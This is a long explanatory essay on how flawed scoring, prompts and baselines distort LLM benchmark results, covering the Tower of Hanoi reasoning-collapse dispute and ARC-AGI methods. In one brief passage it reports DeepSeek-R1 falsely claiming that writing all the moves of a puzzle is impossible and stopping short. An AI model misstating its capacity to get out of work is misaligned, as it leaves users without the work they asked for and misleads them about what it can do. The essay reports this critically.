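Faulty marking can also exaggerate the benefit of a new method by giving the unmodified model too low a score. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found an example in September when they tried to reproduce a method by Li and colleagues. A language model normally runs its layers once each, in a fixed order. Li and colleagues had trained a small network, called a router, to choose which layers to skip or repeat for each question. They reported that this improved scores on mathematics without changing the model's weights.

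The prompt called for only the final answer, "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}". (The command \boxed draws a box around an answer in typeset mathematics.) Replies could be no longer than 50 tokens. Westerhoff and colleagues tried this prompt on 10,000 mathematics questions, without the router. Qwen3-8B copied the word "ANSWER" into the box in 43.8% of its replies. Qwen2.5-3B usually started working through the problem and ran out of tokens before it wrote a box, and it scored 0.1%.

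They then added one worked example to the prompt, the question "What is 1+1?" with a boxed 2 as the answer. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose to 22.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 22.1% to 33.7%. The example showed the models what an answer should look like, but it could hardly have taught them to solve the problems. This overturns any claim that Qwen2.5-3B could solve almost none of them.

Westerhoff and colleagues then tested the router on their reconstruction of the original questions. With the original prompt, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 0.5 to 13.5 points, depending on the difficulty of the questions and on chance in the search that produced the router's training data. The router was mostly repairing the format, since all of its gain came from questions where the unmodified model had failed to write a box. A single rearrangement of the layers, used for every question, raised the score more than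 the router did. Once the prompt contained the 1+1 example, neither the router nor the fixed rearrangement helped any of the four models tested.

The length limit mattered too. These are Qwen2.5-3B's scores on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems:

| Setting | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, 50 tokens | 0.4 |
| With the 1+1 example, 50 tokens | 68.1 |
| Original prompt, 512 tokens | 89.8 |
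| Li and colleagues' reported score without the router | 49.5 |
| Li and colleagues' reported score with the router | 78.1 |

The 89.8% shows that the model could solve most of these problems without having its layers rearranged. It is not a fair comparison with the router, because 512 tokens also let the model write out steps.

Format repair doesn't explain everything Li and colleagues reported. Their baseline for Qwen2.5-3B was far above the 0.4% that Westerhoff and colleagues got, so the two setups must have differed. Two of the other models had little trouble with the format, and Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce the router's reported gains on those models at all, so those gains remain unexplained.

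### Understated baselines in reinforcement learning

The same complaint came up in 2025 about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some replies and not others, often based on whether the answer is correct. Researchers usually measure its effect by comparing the model's scores before and after. If the score before training is too low, training seems to have taught the model something it could already do.

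Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with the model developers' official scores or with standardized tests. Most of the baselines were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in a proper test. Chandak and colleagues suspected ordinary faults, such as badly chosen sampling settings, short length limits and scoring programs that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

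One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8 points. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but the standardized test that Chandak and colleagues relied on gave 64.3%. If the trained model's score is accurate, random rewards added only about 6 points.

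A better test might have raised the trained model's score as well. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because the trained weights had not been released. Their comparison shows that the papers had not established how much the training helped, but it doesn't show that the training didn't help.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did run starting models and trained models under the same conditions. (Prabhu worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.) They found that scores on small tests were very noisy. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens the software picks, moved a model's score on such small tests by 5 to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved it by up to 8 points.

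Several groups had applied reinforcement learning to a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the resulting gains on AIME were no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the original model. Reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5-Math more, and training models on written solutions gave steady improvements across tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME.

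### One character between examples

A template can also lower a score by making the prompt harder for the model to process, even if the marking is sound. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 options that included a new line, a comma and a hash mark. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics.

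On MMLU, the gap between a model's best and worst scores ranged from about 16 to 29 points across the four openly available models tested. Gemma-2-9B scored 60.2% with exclamation marks and 30.8% with question marks. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still varied from 64.2% to 80.2%. The gaps were much smaller on ARC-Challenge, at about 2 to 10 points.

Su and colleagues conclude that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their published scores support this only if different models can have different separators. When the three smaller models all use the same one, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama-3.1-8B can come first only if it gets new lines, its best separator, while its rivals get characters with which they score poorly. A tester could do that deliberately, or might do something similar by accident when copying each model's score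 from a different paper.

Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator raised the average score in every case tested. Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on a common-sense test rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. This suggests that the models had scored low partly because they had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began. The added line contained nothing about the questions, so the low scores with awkward separators understated what the models could do.

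The largest swing is also the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o scored 33.0% on MMLU with question marks and 78.6% with at signs. Su and colleagues scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, but OpenAI's interface didn't provide those, so they searched GPT-4o's written replies for a letter. They replaced the standard search rule after finding that it failed to parse the answers. Some of the 45.6-point difference may come from replies that the new rule also misread.

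### How much sensitivity remains?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the multiple-choice tests in two ways. The rigid method took whichever option the model gave the highest probability, without letting it write a reply. In the other method, the model wrote a reply and a second language model judged whether it matched the correct answer.

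The difference was large in some cases. Under the rigid method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

Rankings also became more stable when a judge replaced the rules. Hua and colleagues measured how well the order of the models under one prompt matched the order under another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, it was 0.96 with either method because the rule-based program recognised equivalent expressions, so a good set of rules can work as well as a judge.

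Some sensitivity to wording remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the same measure for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. For the other 48%, a change of wording could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

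Hua and colleagues take the human checks as evidence that the template has minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for a model's total score, because a new wording fixes about as many answers as it breaks. It is much less convincing for individual questions, whose answers can change with the wording. Random sampling does not explain these changes, because the software always picked the most likely token. If a critic shows a model failing one hard question and a defender gets the right answer by rewording it, both results may be weak evidence of the model's accuracy on such questions in general.

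The two explanations can also be hard to separate. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion weights scored 57 points higher on ARC-Challenge with its best prompt than with its worst, even excluding the prompt that asked for steps. They count this gap as sensitivity to the prompt, but the scoring may be to blame here too, because the model had been trained to reason before answering, and they limited it to 32 tokens and used the same first-character scorer.

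### When the format is part of the task

Sometimes a right answer in the wrong format is a failure. Suppose a company uses a model to sort emails, and its software accepts only four labels as replies. If the model writes a paragraph containing the right label, the software can't use it. A strict scorer measures whether the software can use the replies, which is what the company needs to know, but the score would be poor evidence about whether the model understood the emails.

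Karmakar and Chatterjee found a failure of this kind when they asked models to state their confidence as a number. With one version of the prompt for judging film reviews, Mistral-7B gave a usable number in only 0.2% of its replies, though it usually gave one with other prompts. A program that relied on those numbers would have failed almost every time because of a change in wording that a user might easily make.

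It also matters whether the model had a fair chance to comply. On ARC-Challenge, the prompt asked for reasoning first and the scorer looked for a letter first, so a model could fail by doing what the prompt asked. Qwen2.5-3B's missing boxes, by contrast, were a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt asked for only a boxed answer and the model wrote out its working anyway. One example largely fixed this. Qwen3-8B's copied placeholder is harder to judge, because the instruction "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}" can be taken literally.

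Length limits raise the same issue. Failing to finish within 50 tokens counts against the model if users need answers that short, perhaps because they pay for each token, but not if the tester chose the limit only to save computing time. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend that testers publish their scoring rules and keep the full text of every reply, so that others can rescore the replies without rerunning the model.

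## Did the Tower of Hanoi collapse hold up?

The most public argument over whether a test or a model was at fault began in June 2025, when a team at Apple released a study of reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, has to go from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
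- **Checker Jumping.** A row holds n red checkers, an empty space and n blue checkers. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A number of actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
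- **Blocks World.** Two stacks of blocks have to become one stack in a given order, and only the top block of a stack can move.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They report 25 replies per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A program simulated each list of moves. A reply failed if it included an illegal move, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

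The ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles but worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which for Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks, every model scored close to zero. The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, with most of the token allowance unused.

The result that Shojaee and colleagues stress most is that models given a solution procedure in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, though following a procedure ought to be much easier than inventing one. Claude also solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but failed an 11-move river puzzle, often by the fourth move. The researchers suggest that the models had seen fewer river puzzles in training, and conclude that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

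In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the Tower of Hanoi collapse as support for an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples and break down outside it. He pointed out that a patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, that first-year students write programs to solve it, and that those programs are all over the web. Marcus admitted that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that this doesn't excuse a machine with gigabytes of memory, since we built computers to do such tedious tasks reliably. Mirzadeh told him the team's point was that the models' written reasoning didn't look like a logical process, and that they weren't holding models to a standard that people don't have to meet.

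### River crossings with no solution

One correct objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, and a boat for three at most five, while a boat for four or more can handle any number. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so their puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude Opus, which did most of the drafting. A model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

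Apple's November 2025 revision drops the puzzles with six or more pairs. Apple says these need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. It doesn't say that the original versions were unsolvable. It does fairly point out that in the remaining data, the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs can cross in a boat for two.

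In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the puzzle on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and testing each ten times. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two people, or when it held four and there were up to 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which can take at most five pairs across.

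The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. Because the boat holds four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the other 99 pairs across one at a time. This takes 197 crossings and needs no planning after the first two. Still, the solution is a list of nearly 200 correct moves, which counts against the idea that models can't produce long lists at all.

We therefore can't learn anything about the models from their failures with six or more pairs. The failure with three pairs is a real finding about the models Apple tested, and nobody in this dispute showed those models succeeding with three pairs. Gemini's success suggests that later models have overcome this failure, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly a generation later than those models.

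### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's main objection to the Tower of Hanoi result was that the answers were too long to fit within the models' token limit. In the first version of his comment, he assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. The tokens needed for n disks would then grow as about 5 × (2ⁿ)², and a model would reach a 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, almost exactly where the models failed.

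Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. They go straight to the final list, using roughly ten tokens per move. By Lawsen's corrected formula, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, ten need 10,230 and twelve need 40,950. The list first exceeds the limit at thirteen disks, and Lawsen accepts in the corrected comment that the collapse comes well before that point.

Apple's revision removes the towers with more than twelve disks and adds a better argument, based on where the first wrong move occurs. With eight disks, it typically occurs around move 40 of 255 (a later appendix puts it nearer 50), and with ten disks, within the first 100 or so of 1,023. If the only problem were running out of room, the moves would be correct until the list stopped.

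Lawsen's fallback explanation was that the models had tokens left but stopped anyway. He cites a user who reran the puzzle and got a partial list, with a note that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, quotes DeepSeek-R1 as writing of the ten-disk puzzle that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", which is false. Giving up in this way is a mundane possible explanation for the shrinking chains of thought. It could also explain some early mistakes, since a model that stops tracking the disks may still write a list in the right format. So the evidence about move 40 rules out a shortage of tokens more firmly than it rules out a shortage of effort.

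Lack of effort didn't explain every failure. Goedecke describes a small Qwen model that had been altered to stop refusing requests. It readily attempted the eight-disk puzzle but went wrong about halfway through.

Lawsen also asked models for a shorter answer, a Lua program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote correct programs with what he calls very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. He gives no figures and says he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical sample.

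Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one isn't evidence of reasoning. They compare the argument to a student objecting to an integration exam because software can integrate. Their reply seems right if the question is whether a model could *work out* the procedure. But a model that can recite the procedure has it, which also makes Apple's own result much less surprising, since adding the recursive method to the prompt would hardly help a model that could already write it down. The models failed at carrying out the procedure, which a computer would do in Lawsen's test.

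### What a small error rate does

If a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of earlier moves, it solves the n-disk tower with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). At 99.9% accuracy per move, it succeeds about 77% of the time with eight disks and 36% with ten. Each new disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a steep fall in success, even if there is no particular size at which reasoning breaks down.

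A steady error rate doesn't fit Apple's data, though, so mistakes per move must become more frequent as the puzzle grows. By Marcus's reading of the graphs, Claude solved slightly under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles. At a steady rate, it should have solved a little under 64% with eight disks, but it solved almost none. A first mistake at around move 40 also implies an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate Claude would have failed the five-disk puzzle more than half the time.

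Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for this. To produce each token, a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, using a mechanism called attention. It gives every other token slightly the wrong weight, and these errors add up as the text gets longer. The output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. They assume that the total has q independent parts, roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly win, and that each part follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The accuracy a is then

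a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The last two columns below compare this with a steady error rate, after setting both to 80% at seven disks and letting c be the number of moves. They illustrate the shapes of the curves and are not a fit to Apple's data.

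| Disks | Moves | 99.9% per move | Steady rate, 80% at seven | Accumulating error, 80% at seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 95% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 90% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 64% | 33% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 41% | 9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 17% | 2% |

The accumulating error gives near-perfect scores on small towers and then a sharp drop, which is much closer to what Apple saw. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, across eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. It usually fitted well, but it was off in some cases and failed completely in one. They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. It doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

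Apple tried to rule out a simpler version of the same idea, that long lists fail because the software sometimes picks an unlikely token. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with the temperature at zero, whereas with ordinary sampling it scored 18.2% at eight and failed at nine. (No whole number of successes out of 25 gives 18.2%, so the number of replies evidently varied.) Unlucky sampling is therefore not the cause, but the errors Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the model before the software picks a token, so a temperature of zero would not remove them.

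### One move at a time

To test whether long answers were the problem, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves per request, starting each new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three disks to ten, and Gemini still failed consistently from about eight. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they began to struggle at only four disks, mostly making legal moves that returned them to earlier positions.

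Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and kept track of the disks for the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without their reasoning modes, made one move at a time through a software tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution in one go. They got stuck in loops, and at eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence about 40% of the time when they returned to a position. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the solution in one go lets a model recite moves from its training data. That is plausible, but they ran each model only once, so the comparison is shaky. Their one-go test is more useful for the earlier dispute, because the reasoning versions collapsed there too, even though no reply reached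 the 30,000-token limit.

Shorter answers may still help, despite these two tests. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, through all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk tower without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. For an even number of disks, the usual strategy has two rules. On every other turn, the smallest disk moves to the next peg, going from the third back to the first. On the remaining turns, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, so the model doesn't have to plan ahead or remember anything.

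The software asked for at least three replies to each question and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead. It threw away replies that were badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, because those were wrong more often. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. Waiting for a lead of k votes then picks the right move with probability

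1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each reply has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a model that gives one reply per move has essentially no chance of making a million moves without an error. Voting on each move until one answer leads by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice they weren't fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

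This is an assisted success, since the model relied on the prompt for the method and on the scaffold for the rest. It passes one of Kambhampati's tests, because nobody who knew the answer chose among the replies. It also helps locate the original failure. When each move was a separate question, the error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks, and o3-mini, which had failed in Apple's study, had the lowest error rate of the commercial models Meyerson and colleagues compared this way.

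| Test | Strategy in the prompt | Who keeps track of the disks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, plain | No | The model, in one long answer | Fails at about 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, with the method | Yes | The model, in one long answer | Fails at about the same size |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | None described | Each request gives the position | Fails at about 8 disks |
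| Su and colleagues | None described | The software | Fails earlier |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | The model, for one move, with voting | Solves 20 disks |

The tests used different models, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, a model given a position from the middle of the puzzle but no strategy has to work out where it is in the solution, and it tends to get this wrong. A model given the strategy but required to apply it hundreds of times in one answer makes occasional mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues removed both difficulties, then used voting to catch the remaining errors.

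The narrow finding about Tower of Hanoi held up. The models Apple tested could not reliably write out the solution for eight or more disks in one answer, even when the prompt included the method or the temperature was changed. This failure doesn't show that they lacked the method.

### Losing count of the checkers

Shojaee and colleagues used Checker Jumping to answer the complaint that models already know the Hanoi method. They put an algorithm in the prompt here too, and it didn't help. But the algorithm printed in the paper is a trial-and-error search that tries every legal move from every position and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have to find the solution, so this was a much weaker test of carrying out given steps than the Hanoi version.

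In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who both work at EPFL and Apple, supplied a strategy for recognising and avoiding losing positions. They asked for one move at a time, as Meyerson and colleagues had. OpenAI's o4-mini could not get past 11 checkers of each colour this way, even with voting.

Voting works only when the right answer is more common than the wrong one. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got any given move wrong at most 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. On those few moves, taking more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

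The model usually chose the correct move, which wasn't a hard decision, but then wrote down the new board incorrectly, leaving out one R from a long row. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. The models also made mistakes at largely different points, so the puzzle doesn't have a few uniquely difficult moves.

The paper's method, LEAD, works around this by looking ahead. When the replies for a move disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and chooses the move by a vote among the rest. The model often gets a move right as the second in a sequence even when it gets the same move wrong as the first. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves) in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 (323 moves) in 80%.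 A single solution took many tokens, about 7 million for o4-mini and about 43 million for GPT-5.2.

So Checker Jumping also counts as assisted, on newer models than Apple's. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that labeling each checker individually (R1, R2 and so on) would be a much simpler fix and prevent most of the errors, because Hanoi disks have numbers and models copy those accurately. They didn't test this. If it worked on the models that Apple used, without a strategy in the prompt, a change of notation would have overturned the finding.

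Blocks World has had the least attention. Lawsen objected that the prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, which is a far harder problem than finding any sequence that works, although the scoring accepted both. The prompt in Apple's revision doesn't contain the word "minimum", but the paper's description of the puzzle still gives the shortest solution as the objective. The score also depended heavily on the temperature. With only four blocks, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at zero but got 44.1% with ordinary sampling. None of the retests here included the puzzle, so the finding is best treated as untested. (Researchers had used block-stacking to test planning well before this, and that longer record is a separate matter.)

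### Do newer models still collapse?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues report a similar collapse in models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested the models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then dropped abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%.

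They had reasoned beforehand that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one matching patterns should collapse. That inference doesn't work for Tower of Hanoi. Their paper gives the formula p^(2ⁿ − 1) for the chance of solving a puzzle with n disks when each move is correct with probability p, and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. The same formula applies to a correct method carried out with occasional slips. Any system that makes errors will fail at some number of disks, so what matters is whether that number is rising and whether the failures look like slips or like confusion about the rules.

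Searches in early December 2026 turned up no Tower of Hanoi test of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, though someone may have run one. Goedecke reports that newer models reliably do long manual tasks that older ones cut short, such as counting to 100 in both English and French. He also notes that language models were producing new mathematical results almost daily in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that reasoning models had met a fundamental barrier in 2025, whatever the explanation for the eight-disk result.

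The original test may also be getting harder to run. Goedecke found it difficult to make GPT-5.6 Sol do such tasks by hand because it tends to write a program instead. A program is the better way to solve the puzzle, but a tester measuring how many moves the model can write without a mistake has to forbid programs and check that the model complied.

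## Does training on a puzzle's examples reveal an ability or supply one?

The Tower of Hanoi has a published solution, so a model can learn the method in training. In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet released a set of puzzles meant to prevent this. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Language models did badly on them for years, and the first large improvements came in 2024 from methods that did much more than reword the prompt. One method updated a model's weights separately for each puzzle. Another had a model write thousands of programs per puzzle and kept only those that fit the examples.

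### Finding the rule in a few coloured grids

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, enough practice on a familiar kind of test can produce a high score, so the score is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI). He wanted to compare people and machines without relying on language or other acquired knowledge (Mitchell, 2021, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*).

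Each puzzle has two to seven pairs of grids, and each grid has up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Applying the puzzle's rule to the first grid in a pair produces the second. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce its partner with every cell correct, usually in at most two attempts.

Here is a puzzle much easier than the real ones. In the first pair, a black 3 × 3 grid with one blue cell in the top row becomes a grid with a blue top row. In the second, a red cell in the bottom row becomes a red bottom row. The test grid has a green cell in the middle row. The first pair fits the rule "colour the top row", but the second doesn't, so the answer is a green middle row.

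*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 9.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21.0% on the public evaluation puzzles. People averaged 60.2%, but 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten people who tried them, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) quotes Chollet as saying that even children can do these puzzles and that language models score low because the puzzles resist memorisation. He described the models as "basically frozen at inference time", meaning that their weights don't change while they answer. On this view, a model can apply what it learned in training but cannot put together a new method for a new problem.

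### Training on one puzzle at a time

If frozen weights are the obstacle, one response is to unfreeze them. Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on the examples supplied with a test problem before the model answers. Akyürek and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied it to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, in four steps:

1. Take a puzzle with three example pairs. Hide the output of the third pair and use the other two as its examples. Do the same for the first and second pairs. This gives three practice puzzles with known answers, and shuffling the examples gives more.
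2. Rotate or flip every grid in a practice puzzle, or swap colours throughout. In the easy puzzle above, a quarter turn changes rows into columns everywhere, so the copy still has a consistent rule. Each real puzzle can yield up to 250 practice puzzles.
3. Train the model briefly on the practice puzzles. The original weights stay fixed, and only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, changes. Each real puzzle gets its own adapter.
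4. Give the model several transformed versions of the real test grid, undo the transformation on each answer, and hold a vote. The three most common answers from each transformation go into a final vote, which picks two answers to submit.

Let d_j be the practice puzzle that hides the output of pair j, let t be a transformation, and let L measure the model's error. Step 3 adjusts the adapter to reduce the sum of L(t(d_j)) over all pairs and transformations. The model never receives the answer to the real test grid.

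On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The second figure includes the voting, so the change in weights may not account for the whole gain. The same procedure reached 53.0% on another team's model, and adding a system that writes programs raised this to 61.9%, slightly above the human average. The combined system scored only 47.5% on puzzles the organisers keep hidden. The gap might exist because the hidden puzzles are harder, because the models had seen the public ones in training, or because the researchers used 80 of the public ones to choose their settings.

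The 18.3% is the score of a Llama 3 model that Akyürek and colleagues had already trained on a large set of artificial puzzles in the same style. They did this before any test-time training because the ordinary model did poorly. The well-known comparison therefore measures only the effect of the test-time training.

A smaller Llama model, tested on 80 puzzles, solved about six times as many after test-time training as before. Leaving out the rotated, flipped and recoloured copies cut the number solved by 55%. Training on each pair separately, without other pairs as examples, cut it by 38%. Using one shared adapter for all the puzzles, instead of a separate one for each, cut it by 24%.

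The first result means that much of the improvement depended on the researchers supplying the fact that rotating or recolouring a puzzle leaves its rule intact. The shared adapter is evidence in the other direction, because it kept roughly 70% of the gain without a separate set of weights for each rule.

A second experiment by Akyürek and colleagues avoids both complications by using the language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, with no artificial practice tasks or transformed copies. Llama 3.1 scored 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt and 57.8% after training on the same ten examples. Training on the ten pairs one by one gave only 51.5%, so most of the improvement came from practice at using some examples to answer another. Matching brackets was among the tasks that improved most, but the score for evaluating true-or-false expressions, which takes several steps of calculation, fell from 85.7%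 to 80.4%.

### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Greenblatt did not change GPT-4o's weights. He gave it each puzzle as images and as text, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles. He asked the model to work out the rule and write a Python program that applied it. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle and ran them on the example pairs. For the twelve most promising, he showed GPT-4o the program's output and asked for corrections, which produced about 3,000 more programs. He then chose answers by a vote among the programs that got every example right, and submitted up to three answers per puzzle.

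The method solved 50% of 100 puzzles from the public test set, with a standard error of about 5 points. (With two answers per puzzle instead of three, it solved 48%.) The versions he tried along the way show where the improvement came from:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Richer text, new worked examples | 1,024 | 30% |
| Same prompt, more programs | 2,048 | 34% |
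| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| With corrections added | about 8,000 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Greenblatt estimates that the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without corrections.

Some of GPT-4o's failures came from misreading the grids, not from failing to find the rules. It could not read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 × 12, and it was bad at reading even 8 × 8 grids. A test that used only images would have measured vision as much as reasoning. Greenblatt's richer text listed the connected cells of the same colour and the cells that differed between the input and the output. The score rose by 5 points with the same number of programs, though he had also changed the worked examples. Listing the changed cells also completes part of the task for the model, since spotting what changed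 is often the first step towards finding the rule.

ARC Prize, which runs the tests and the competitions, reports in its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that he scored 43.0% on hidden puzzles, using 2,048 programs per puzzle. Because these puzzles were hidden, memorised public answers don't explain most of the result.

### Where did the skill come from?

A search with a checker can make a very unreliable solver look reliable. If each program has probability p of being right, at least one of n independent programs is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that gets a puzzle right once in 2,000 attempts therefore has a 92% chance of producing a right program in 5,000 attempts. Checking the programs against the example pairs then identifies the right one, provided that no wrong program also fits them. Success that takes thousands of attempts doesn't show that the model has the ability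 to solve the puzzle.

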